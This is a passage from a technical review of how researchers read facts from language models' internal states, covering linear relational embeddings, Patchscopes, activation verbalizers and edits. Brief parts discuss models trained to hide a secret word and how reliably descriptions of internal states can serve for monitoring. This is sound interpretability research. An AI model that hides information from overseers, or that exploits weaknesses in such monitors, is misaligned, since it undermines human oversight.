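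Default answers can inflate agreement even when the score is low. If the model in the example above is certain every time, its score is only 0.28, but a constant readout would agree with it on 80 percent of subjects.

### Separating the anchor from the subject

Rohweder and colleagues directly tested how much of an LRE's success depends on the subject. They kept the anchor and replaced the subject term, the part of the LRE that depends on the subject's state.

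A clean comparison requires pairs of relations with the same subjects. This comparison used the sport and playing position of 24 athletes, and the capital and largest city of 22 countries where the two cities differ and OLMo can name both correctly. The table shows how many times the top token was the first token of the gold object.

| What they added to the anchor | Position (of 24) | Sport (of 24) | Capital (of 22) | Largest city (of 22) |
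|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject's own term | 19 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| The subject's term from the paired relation | 21 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| The subject's entity lens vector | 18 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Nothing | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Another subject's entity lens vector | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The row with nothing added shows how often the LRE is right using only its anchor, which gives the same default answer for every subject. For playing positions, the anchor alone is right for 7 of the 24 athletes. The full LRE is right for 19, so the other 12 require the subject term. For countries, the anchor alone is never right, which is unsurprising because each country has a different capital and a single default could match at most one.

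Adding another subject's vector to the anchor tests whether the subject term has to belong to the right subject, or whether any similar vector would move the anchor towards a plausible position. The score is 6, no better than with nothing added. These vectors come from the entity lens, so the score should be compared with the 18 hits for the subject's own entity lens vector. The paper is inconsistent about whether the other subject was of the same type. If the athletes' vectors were replaced with those of countries, for example, the control would be weaker, because it would not show that one athlete's vector cannot substitute for another's.

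Using the paired relation's term keeps the subject but changes the question. Adding an athlete's term from the sport relation to the anchor for positions gives the right position 21 times. The anchor seems to determine the kind of answer, while the subject term seems to contribute information about the athlete that is useful for both questions. The largest-city relation is a partial exception, since its score falls from 12 to 8.

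The LRE's errors also suggest that it uses the subject, because a default would have given the same wrong city each time. Instead, the LRE sometimes repeated the country's name, as for Kazakhstan, or gave a well-known city connected to it, such as Geneva for Switzerland or Paris for Morocco.

Most of the LRE's success on these four relations therefore depends on the subject. The experiment does not cover gender, continents or universities, where default answers are the greatest concern. Rohweder and colleagues note that the father and mother relations would have been the strongest test, because they share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer, but the LREs for both almost never produce the right name.

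### Edit success and training frequency

Merullo and colleagues studied LREs at several stages of a model's training. They noticed that LRE faithfulness can be high simply because a model predicts the same token very often, as happens early in training. To avoid this problem of default answers, they rely mainly on edit success, which measures how often changing the subject state makes the model give a chosen new answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

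A default answer does not help with this. The size and direction of the change come from the LRE's matrix and the difference between the old and new output states. The anchor is the same for both states, so it cancels out of the difference.

With this score, they found that edit success in the OLMo models had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training text. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Average edit success was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects appear together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the stage of training at which a relation reached the threshold did not matter.

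How often a subject and its attribute appear together seems to matter for edit success, even when the model usually answers correctly. OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but edit success is only 44 percent. A star and its constellation appear together about 21 times on average. The evidence is correlational, because nobody trained a second model on altered data to see whether edit success would change.

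The pattern is different for LRE faithfulness. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that it had a rank correlation of 0.57 with object frequency, 0.46 with the frequency of subject and object together, and 0.14 with subject frequency. Object frequency has the highest correlation of the three, as one would expect if common answers inflate the match rate.

This is only weak evidence. The two papers used different models and different kinds of correlation, and with 28 relations, the difference between 0.57 and 0.46 could easily be noise. Rohweder and colleagues also estimated how likely the model is to produce each answer token after a few generic phrases. If general preferences for common tokens drove LRE faithfulness, these estimates should have predicted it, but the correlation was −0.11.

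### Choosing settings on the subjects being scored

Choosing a readout's settings can also raise its agreement. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and $\beta$ for each LRE. Some of these will do well on the scored subjects by luck, so the best score is partly due to luck.

The inflation from picking the best combination depends mainly on the number of subjects. Suppose all 36 combinations have a true match rate of 50 percent and their errors are independent. The best combination would then score about 71 percent on average with 24 subjects, and about 53 percent with 950. In practice, neighbouring layers and similar values of $\beta$ give similar results, so the real inflation is probably much smaller. But it should still be larger for capitals, with 24 countries, than for fathers, with over 900 people, which exaggerates the difference between the two relations.

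The anchor experiment has a similar weakness. Rohweder and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3 after looking at an earlier version of the analysis on the same 24 athletes and on 12 countries, seven of which are in the final set.

Hernandez and colleagues chose each relation's layer by edit success, not by LRE faithfulness, so this choice inflates the match rate less directly. It does affect the correlation of 0.84 they report between the two scores, which they take as a sign that LREs with a causal influence on the model also match its answers. They had also set $\beta$ to the value that made the two scores agree best. When they chose the other settings to maximise LRE faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74.

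This problem is less likely to affect the results of Lu and colleagues, who used the same middle layer for every relation in a model and scored each map on held-out subjects. Their average of 0.53 to 0.56 suggests that linear maps would agree with the model well above the constant baseline even without favourable settings.

### Small samples

OLMo's LRE faithfulness for capitals is 87.5 percent, or 21 of 24 countries. The 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 69 to 96 percent, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. For universities, faithfulness is 59 percent, with an interval from 49 to 69 percent. For fathers, the sample is so large that the uncertainty is only one or two percentage points either way.

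Small samples also limit comparisons. In the anchor experiment, the paired relation's term gave 21 correct positions and the athlete's own term gave 19. Both used the same 24 athletes, so the comparison depends on how many athletes changed from wrong to right or the reverse. Even if only two changed, both from wrong to right, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.5, so there is no evidence that the paired term is better. The difference between 19 for the athlete's own term and 7 for the anchor alone is much more secure, because its p-value would be at most about 0.02 however the correct positions overlap.

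These calculations treat the readout as fixed, but its result also depends on the examples used to build it. Rohweder and colleagues rebuilt only the anchor for positions, 500 times, each time from eight different athletes. The number of hits ranged from 17 to 20 with the subject's own term, and from 7 to 20 with the entity lens vector, with an average of 14.7 for the latter. A single draw could therefore have made the entity lens look as good as the LRE or no better than the anchor alone. The interval for 18 of 24 does not include this variation, because it accounts only for the choice of test subjects.

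### Controls for a reported score

A match rate is much easier to interpret if researchers report the following with it:

- **The most common answer.** They should find the model's most frequent answer on separate subjects and score it as a constant readout. It also helps to give the readout's agreement on the subjects for which the model gave some other answer, such as the 37 people without "University".
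- **Shuffled subjects.** The average score after many shuffles shows what the readout gets from its overall habits. Where subjects fall into obvious groups, a second shuffle within the groups shows whether it distinguishes their members.
- **Held-out selection.** Researchers should choose the layer, $\beta$ and the wording of the prompt on one set of subjects and score the readout on another. The worked examples should come from the first set too.
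- **Intervals.** These should reflect both the test subjects and the examples used to build the readout, which means redrawing the examples several times.
- **Whole objects.** A readout that generates text can be scored on the full name. An LRE predicts only one token, so for universities the shared words would have to go into the prompt, as in "attended the University of". Rohweder and colleagues made the same kind of correction for years when they moved the space into the prompt. Where this is impractical, researchers can report a separate score for objects whose first token is unique.

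## Does a Patchscope read the state or answer the question itself?

Linear readouts rarely recover a company's chief executive from GPT-J's states, but a Patchscope does so 47.8 percent of the time. The name may be in the state in a form that a linear map cannot extract. But a Patchscope runs the state through many of the model's own layers, and those layers may supply the name.

### How a Patchscope extracts an attribute

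Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested attribute extraction on GPT-J with facts from the LRE dataset. For the largest city in the United States, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a Wikipedia passage that mentions the United States, and store the subject state (at "States") from one layer, the source layer.
2. Start a second run on the prompt "The largest city in x", where "x" is a placeholder.
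3. At a chosen target layer, replace the state at "x" with the stored state, and let the run continue.
4. Check whether "New York City" appears in the next 20 tokens.

The second run can access the Wikipedia passage only through the stored state. A readout counts as correct if it succeeds at any target layer, and the published accuracy averages these results over source layers.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the Patchscope with a trained probe on 12 relations and 1,453 examples. The table shows seven of the relations.

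| Relation | Probe (%) | Patchscope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Food's country of origin | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Object's category | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The Patchscope was significantly better on six of the 12 relations, including the first four in the table. The probe was significantly better only for an object's category.

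The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage. A probe can choose only objects that appeared in its training examples, and almost every company has a different chief executive, so the right name is usually not an option. The probe's score of 5.0 percent is therefore weak evidence about what the state contains. When there are only a few possible answers, as for the phase of a substance, the Patchscope's extra attempts matter more.

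### Facts in the later layers

Suppose the state at "Davis" identifies Miles Davis but contains nothing else about him. If a researcher inserts this state in place of "x" at an early layer in "The instrument played by x", the remaining layers can supply "trumpet", just as they would if the prompt contained his name. The Patchscope then succeeds even though the state never contained the attribute.

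If a researcher inserts the embedding of a one-token name such as "France" before the first layer, the effect is the same as typing "France" into the prompt, so a correct answer shows only that the model can answer the question. If the researcher inserts a state after the last layer, no layers are left to run, and the Patchscope becomes the logit lens. The target layer therefore determines how much the later layers can contribute, but a rule that accepts any target layer does not record which one was used.

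Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the state identifies the subject, and $k$ the share of those in which the model then supplies the right object. If the state supplied only the subject and the model looked up the object itself, accuracy would be about $qk$. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J can complete from an ordinary prompt, so $k$ is close to 1. Lookup alone could therefore give an accuracy of nearly $q$ on every relation.

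The results by layer fit this explanation. The Patchscope consistently beat the probe in early source layers, and nearly all the cases where it did worse were in later ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the later decline to a shift towards the next word, as Hernandez and colleagues did for LREs. But lookup would also explain the early advantage, because an early state may identify the subject before the model has added many facts about it, while a probe needs the attribute itself to be readable.

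The same ambiguity affects longer descriptions. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied a Patchscope to the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, the states from the first two layers produced a description of Wales. By layer 6, the output described Diana and gave the years of her birth and death. The state at layer 6 may already have contained those years, or it may only have identified her, and later layers supplied the years. In another test, they inserted states from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B, and the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's. The larger model may be better at decoding the state, or it may just have more stored information about the subject.

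### A baseline that never receives the state

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared readouts with a baseline in which the model receives the original passage and the question as ordinary text, with no hidden state. If the baseline works as well as the readout, the test does not require what they call privileged information, which is information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it.

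They used six of the relations that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tested. Besides Patchscopes, they tested Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about the states of all the tokens in a passage. In each case, the reader (the model that receives the states) was built from the same model as the target (the model under study).

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
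|---|---|---|
| Patchscope (one state) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT (states of all tokens) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The Patchscope scores are probably less reliable than the others. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama test one input at a time instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The paper also doesn't make clear whether they took the state from the last token of the subject's name or from the last token of the whole passage, where it might contain less about the subject. Still, 0.49 is well below the score of the text-only baseline, even though the Patchscope could succeed at any of 32 target layers and the baseline had one attempt.

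The reader and the target share the same knowledge, so a perfect readout of the target's stored facts would give roughly the answers that the model gives when asked directly. Li and colleagues' argument that a reader with privileged information should beat the baseline therefore does not hold for these facts. The tie between LIT and the baseline shows that the benchmark cannot distinguish reading a stored attribute from looking it up, so it leaves open which of the two LIT does.

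They then tested whether the states contain enough of the passage to reconstruct it and answer from the text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 states, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama. When the separate model had the states of all tokens, its reconstructions were nearly perfect and Llama's answers averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. LIT could therefore get its score just by recovering the text.

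With a single state, the answers averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for the Patchscope and about 0.1 for a Patchscope limited to one source layer and one target layer. The reconstructions from single states were poor. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

Both places in this mistake are soccer stadiums, so the state seems to have kept the kind of place but lost its name. This is the opposite of the assumption behind the lookup explanation. Li and colleagues think the model is unlikely to have added information to the reconstructions, since the training rewards exact copying. This is only one example, but it suggests that text recovered from a single state may reflect attributes as well as the original words.

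### Teaching the target facts that the reader lacks

A better test gives the target knowledge that the reader does not have. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on about 36,000 synthetic biographies and interviews, ran them on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and passed the states to readers without this training. There were three versions of the data:

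- **Original.** The attributes fit common associations with the name. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- **Shuffled.** The same attributes belong to different people. Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing.
- **Fantasy.** The names and attributes are made up. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

In the Llama experiments, LIT named the right country for 72 percent of people in the original version, 3 percent in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version. Patchscopes also scored zero on all six fantasy attributes.

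Li and colleagues then scored the readouts of the shuffled target's states against the original countries, and LIT's answers matched 94 percent of the time. Given a state from a model that had learned that Mohammad Aziz is from France, the reader would usually have answered Pakistan. These answers reflect what Llama associates with the name, not what the target had learned.

The Patchscope seemed to do better on the shuffled data for sports (24 percent) and board games (27 percent). To check this, Li and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without giving it any hidden state, and counted a success if any answer was right. The ordinary Llama scored 19 percent on both, so most of the Patchscope's successes could be lucky guesses.

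They also reversed the mismatch by training only the reader on fantasy facts. This did not lower Patchscope accuracy, which ranged from 24 to 50 percent across the six attributes, compared with 18 to 47 percent when both models had learned fantasy facts. The reader may have been recalling its own training, but guessing may also account for part of the accuracy, because there were at most ten possible answers per attribute and 32 target layers.

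The zero scores are harder to interpret. When asked to complete sentences about the invented people, the fantasy target was right 50 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. But it may retrieve a favourite food only when a prompt asks for it, in which case the food would not be in the state for "My name is Gravos Brixuna". The reader had also never seen the word "Zephyrball", so it might be unable to produce the word even from a state that contained it. The shuffled data avoid this vocabulary problem, but they don't show whether the attribute was in the state.

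A probe could help answer this, and Li and colleagues trained one on a larger fantasy dataset. It was right for 18 to 38 percent of held-out people, compared with 10 percent for guessing among ten equally common answers. The states seem to contain some of this information, but the evidence is weak because the test set had only 40 people.

The reader's answer can also depend on the wording of the question. For a passage about a New Zealand coin, LIT named the New Zealand dollar when the question tentatively suggested the forint, but agreed when the question said that the currency must be the shekel.

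### The purple broccoli

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead put the unexpected attribute in the source passage. They ran a model on a sentence introducing a purple broccoli, took the states at "broccoli", and inserted them into the prompt "The color of x is green or purple?". The word "broccoli" alone favours green, so a Patchscope that uses only the object's identity should give the wrong answer.

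The score was how often the answer was the colour from the passage, averaged over both orders of the two options. In four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the score was lower for objects with a strong usual colour than for objects without one. The difference averaged 18.84 percent and ranged from 11.84 to 28.47 percent. For objects with a strong usual colour, the Patchscope gave the passage's colour only 23 to 48 percent of the time, while random guessing would give it 50 percent of the time.

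Gong and colleagues conclude that the model's prior associations override what the state encodes. This is plausible, but the associations could also affect the state itself. The model might encode "purple" less strongly in a state for broccoli than in one for an object that comes in many colours. Part of the error would then come from the state, and the reader would be reporting it more accurately than the score suggests.

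Their correction uses the text-only answer. At each step of the generation, they run the question twice, once with the inserted state and once with the word "broccoli" written out. If $z_{\text{state}}$ and $z_{\text{text}}$ are the scores that the two runs give to every token, the corrected probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{state}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{text}}\right]$$

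where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the inserted state gives "green" 3.0 and "purple" 2.4, while the written word gives them 4.0 and 1.0. The uncorrected answer is "green". With $\alpha = 1$, "green" gets $2 \times 3.0 - 4.0 = 2.0$ and "purple" gets $2 \times 2.4 - 1.0 = 3.8$, so the answer changes to "purple".

In the more stable of the two versions tested, the correction raised the score for colours from 23 to 56 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 48 to 73 percent in Qwen3 4B. But the correct answer in this test is always the less expected option, and subtracting the model's expectations favours that option even if the state is uninformative. If the inserted state gave both colours a score of 2.0, the correction with $\alpha = 1$ would lower "green" to 0 and raise "purple" to 3.0. A fair test would include passages about green broccoli, to check that the corrected readout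 still gives "green".

The results without fixed options are stronger evidence. When the prompt gave a few examples and let the model name any colour, the score rose from 5–18 percent to 48–70 percent. Penalising "green" makes every other colour more likely, not only "purple", so the penalty alone is less likely to produce "purple" here. The states therefore probably contain some of the colour information that the uncorrected Patchscope misses.

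### Newer readers

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to the concern that readers only recover the input text. They fine-tuned models on about a million examples to answer questions about inserted states, and built a version of the shuffled test with 100 invented people. The readers had never seen the facts about these people, or any states from a fine-tuned model.

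For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent with an untrained reader, which is a Patchscope, to about 14 percent with full training. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 percent. Some of the improvement could come from better guessing, because training also teaches a reader to give short, definite answers. Giving the trained reader another person's state would measure how much. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for 35 percent accuracy on open-ended questions about six attributes.

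Their results also support the possibility that the attributes are only weakly present in the states. The fine-tuned models answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the states may not encode this knowledge robustly.

Another test used models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The reader named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method based on internal states. This is better evidence that a reader can recover something the target learned, because a secret word is harder to guess than a favourite sport and was not in the input text.

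A natural-language autoencoder trains one model to describe a state in English and another to rebuild the state from the description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one such pair by using the second model to judge descriptions. The true description beat descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons. It beat a version of itself with one false claim only 60.2 percent of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is not clearly better than chance. The false claims were about the content of the conversation, which should be easier to get right than what the model knows or intends. A description can therefore identify a state very reliably even if its individual claims are unreliable.

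*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps that a Patchscope combines. One model reconstructs text from a state, and a separate, frozen model answers questions given only that text. The second model can still use its own knowledge, but readers can inspect the text it was given. If that text mentions Miles Davis but not a trumpet, and the answer is "trumpet", the second model must have supplied the instrument.

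### Does the original claim survive?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They write that later computation can add information to the inserted state, so a Patchscope's output may contain information that the state did not store. They claim that the information can be decoded from the state through the later computation.

None of these experiments contradicts that claim, but the claim is weak. By the same standard, the words "Miles Davis" contain his instrument, his birthplace and his record label, because a model that has learned about him can produce all three from his name. The comparison with probes also encourages the stronger interpretation that the state itself encodes the attribute.

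Some choices of layer have a better defence. The model under study also uses its later layers to answer the ordinary prompt. If a researcher takes a state from layer 15 and inserts it at layer 15, the state passes only through layers that also follow it in the original run. A correct answer then suggests that the model's later layers can produce the attribute from that state, even if the attribute is not yet explicit. This is relevant to faithfulness because the model may answer ordinary prompts in a similar way.

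The defence fails if the researcher inserts the layer-15 state at layer 2. The state then passes through layers 3 to 15 a second time, including early MLPs like those that Geva and colleagues found add facts about the subject. The attribute may come from this extra pass, which does not occur when the model answers an ordinary prompt. Scoring each pair of source and target layers separately would show how many successes depend on the extra pass.

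### Separating stored attributes from recomputed ones

A counterfactual passage is the most direct test for attributes that can change with context, such as colours and locations. The passages should include both expected and unexpected attributes, so that a bias in either direction lowers the score. The method is less suitable for facts in the model's weights. A passage stating that Miles Davis plays the violin would test whether the state carries that statement, not whether it normally carries "trumpet".

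For learned facts, the reader should not have learned the fact itself, but should have learned all the words needed to express it, as in the shuffled data. The researcher also needs evidence that the attribute is in the state, for example from a probe that works on held-out people. Otherwise, a failure could mean either that the state lacks the attribute or that the reader can't extract it.

A text-only baseline is more informative for individual questions than as an average. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs that the target and the reader answer differently, and checking whether the reader's answer changes when it receives the target's state. Suppose the target gives Manila as the largest city in the Philippines, and the reader, asked in plain text, gives Quezon City. If the reader switches to Manila when it receives the target's state, but not when it receives its own state for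 the same text, the change must come from a difference between the two states. The two models would need to be closely related, such as two fine-tuned copies of one model. When Li and colleagues used Ministral to read Llama's states, LIT's accuracy was at most 20 percent on all six relations.

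## What does editing the representation prove?

If the state for Miles Davis contains "trumpet" and the model uses that information, changing the right part of the state should change the answer. Researchers test this by editing the state partway through a run and letting the remaining layers continue. But an edit can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model normally answers, and it can fail even when the readout is right.

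### Turning the trumpet into a guitar

An LRE predicts the output state from the subject state, and Hernandez and colleagues run it backwards. They take the output state $o$ that GPT-J computes for Miles Davis and the output state $o'$ for Cat Stevens, whose instrument is the guitar. They then look for the change $\Delta s$ in the Davis state that should turn $o$ into $o'$. The anchor cancels out, which leaves:

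$$W\,\Delta s = o' - o \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

They add $\Delta s$ to the state at "Davis" and let the model finish the prompt. The edit succeeds if "guitar" is now the top token.

In practice, the full inverse $W^{-1}$ works badly, and an example with two components shows why. Suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix} \qquad o' - o = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

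The first component of the state has a strong effect on the output and the second has almost none. Full inversion divides each desired change by its factor, which gives $\Delta s = (-1, 100)$. Multiplying by $W$ gives exactly $(-2, 1)$, the desired change. But the edit moves the second state component by 100, and the derivatives in $W$ describe the model only near the states where the researchers computed them. A state moved that far is probably unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Small factors are also easy to misestimate. If the true factor were 0.03, the same edit would move the second output component by 3 instead of 1.

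A low-rank inverse inverts only the large factor and ignores the small one, which gives $\Delta s = (-1, 0)$. The output then changes by $(-2, 0)$, so a modest edit gets the first component right but misses the second. Real matrices are not diagonal, but a singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate directions with one factor each, so the same reasoning applies. Hernandez and colleagues choose how many directions to keep for each relation. In their tests, edit success improved up to about 256 directions and then declined, because the weak directions make the edit less effective. LRE faithfulness stayed level, since those directions do no harm when the LRE predicts an answer.

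The scaling factor $\beta$ is another difference between reading and editing. GPT-J's LREs match the model best with $\beta = 2.25$, and by the algebra the edit should then be divided by 2.25. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits needed to be larger than this, so they left out the division. The map they invert to change GPT-J's answers therefore differs from the one that best reproduces them.

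### Interpreting edit success

Edit success averaged 0.81 over the 47 relations, compared with 0.59 for LRE faithfulness, and was higher for almost every relation. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a linear approximation can be good enough for editing even when it doesn't fully capture the model's computation. But editing is also easier than reading out the answer, because the answer is already supplied in $o'$, the model's own output state for a guitarist. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the number of directions to maximise edit success.

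Because $o'$ contains the answer, the edit might work only by writing "guitar" at the position of "Davis" for later layers to copy. Two baselines test this by replacing the subject state with $o'$ or with the row of the unembedding matrix for "guitar". A third baseline replaces the subject state with Cat Stevens's, which gives an upper bound on the edit's expected success. Across layers, the LRE edit's success closely followed this upper bound and differed from that of the two baselines that insert the answer. Copying is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the edit works.

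However, inserting Cat Stevens's state replaces everything about Miles Davis, including his birthplace and his genre, so matching that baseline doesn't show that the LRE edit changes only the instrument. In one published example, GPT-J gives "walked" as the past tense of "close" after an edit. The edited state probably represents a different verb, rather than "close" with one attribute changed.

Edit success and LRE faithfulness correlate at 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. When Hernandez and colleagues chose the settings for agreement, the GPT-J correlation fell to 0.74, which reduces the shared variance from 71 to 55 percent. They suggest that a state can remain readable at layers where an edit comes too late, because attention has already passed on information about the original subject.

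The correlation also depends on $\beta$. It was 0.58 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.30 at $\beta = 0$, where the LRE is a constant readout. The correlation at $\beta = 0$ can't reflect anything about individual subjects' states. One possible explanation is that relations with few possible answers are easier both to guess and to edit. Even a correlation of 0.84 across relations would not show that, within one relation, the facts a readout gets right are the ones that edits can change.

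### Exchanging one country for another

The Jacobian lens assigns a direction to every token at each layer, and Gurnee and colleagues edit a state by exchanging the strengths of two of these directions. With the directions for "France" and "China" as the columns of a matrix $V$, the edit is

$$c = V^{\dagger}h \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If "France" has a strength of 3 and "China" 0.5, then "France" has 0.5 and "China" 3 after the swap. The rest of the state stays the same. An LRE edit changes one state at one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues make this swap at every token position over a band of middle layers.

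The researchers tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the same France-to-China swap gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Anthropic argues that all four answers must draw on one shared representation of the country, since editing a separate copy for one question would have left the other answers unchanged.

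The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap put the intended answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. Results at the original strength varied greatly by category:

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

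Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. The model may handle small numbers in another part of its representations, or the lens directions for number words may be slightly wrong. A failed swap doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The successful swaps are good evidence for a readout of "France", but they don't confirm a readout of "Paris" from the same state because, as with Patchscopes, later layers may look up the capital of whichever country the state encodes.

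Gurnee and colleagues edited representations while models answered questions with an unstated intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, the swap succeeded 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs. If the "ant" direction worked only because it contained some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

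They also estimated the direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging states from prompts that imply the concept. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they held the lens part at its original values. A probe could therefore read a concept accurately from the larger part of its representation, even though that part has little direct influence on the answer.

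Agreement with the output was a poor predictor of these effects. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching the next token, but removing its directions on the multi-step questions changed the output about twice as much as removing those of the logit lens or the tuned lens. Swaps made with it also changed the answer more often in all three models.

### Removing what the lens reads

The opposite test is to remove the representations. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions from the state at each position, over a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, or on SQuAD, where the answer appears in a passage the model has just read. Gurnee and colleagues count one-step factual recall among the tasks that can proceed without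 these representations, and Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among those that do not involve them.

The evidence about facts is mixed. MMLU includes the right answer among its options and SQuAD includes it in the passage, so neither requires the model to produce a fact from a name alone. TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, does require this. On TriviaQA, the removal lowered Sonnet 4.5's score well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

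Gurnee and colleagues also never removed the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, to avoid simply blocking the word it was about to say. For "The capital of France is", "Paris" would be one of these tokens, at least at the position where the model answers. If a lens reads "Paris" there and the model still answers "Paris" after the removal, this shows that the model can answer without the directions for the other words the lens lists. It doesn't test whether the model uses the direction for "Paris".

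A high match rate on simple facts is therefore weak evidence that what the lens reads produces the answers. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 worked with a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in four tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (Gabriel García Márquez became Victor Hugo). But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens identified the language correctly in every case, but changing what it read affected only some of the tasks. The test used only eight passages, though the pattern was very consistent. Researchers may therefore need to test faithfulness separately for different tasks as well as different relations.

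### Sufficiency and necessity

Swapping France for China reliably changes the model's answers about simple facts, yet the model still gets many simple facts right when the directions the lens reads are removed. These results are compatible because a swap tests whether changing a representation is enough to change the answer (sufficiency), while a removal tests whether the model can still answer without it (necessity). Even without the lens directions, the rest of the state may identify France well enough for the model to answer "Paris".

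| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting the representation gives the intended answer | Later layers can turn it into that answer | Whether the model normally relies on it |
| Inserting it has no effect | This edit is not enough at this place and strength | Whether the information is elsewhere or in another form |
| Removing it destroys the answer | The model needed something that the removal damaged | Whether that was the attribute, the subject's identity or something more general |
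| Removing it leaves the answer intact | The model has a way to answer without it | Whether the model uses it when it is available |

An edit can show that a readout is faithful only if its effect reflects the model's normal computation. One safeguard is to insert only values that the model produces. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on a second prompt, copies the whole state or only a few directions from that run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

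### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses interchange interventions to test whether an edit changes only one attribute. Suppose a method identifies certain directions as representing a city's continent. If a researcher copies the values along those directions from Tokyo's state into Paris's, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer "French" when asked what people in Paris speak.

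The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each. For a chosen attribute, it defines three scores:

- **Cause** is the share of edits after which the model gives the second entity's value for the chosen attribute.
- **Isolation** is the share of answers about the first entity's other attributes that stay the same, averaged over those attributes.
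- **Disentanglement** is the average of the two.

If the model places Paris in Asia in 90 percent of trials and keeps 60 percent of its other answers, the disentanglement score is 75 percent.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, using the subject state. A sparse autoencoder represents a state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The adversarial probe finds directions whose removal makes an attribute hard for a linear classifier to recover. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions whose exchange produces the intended answer, and the multi-task version also trains them to leave other attributes unchanged.

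| Method | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
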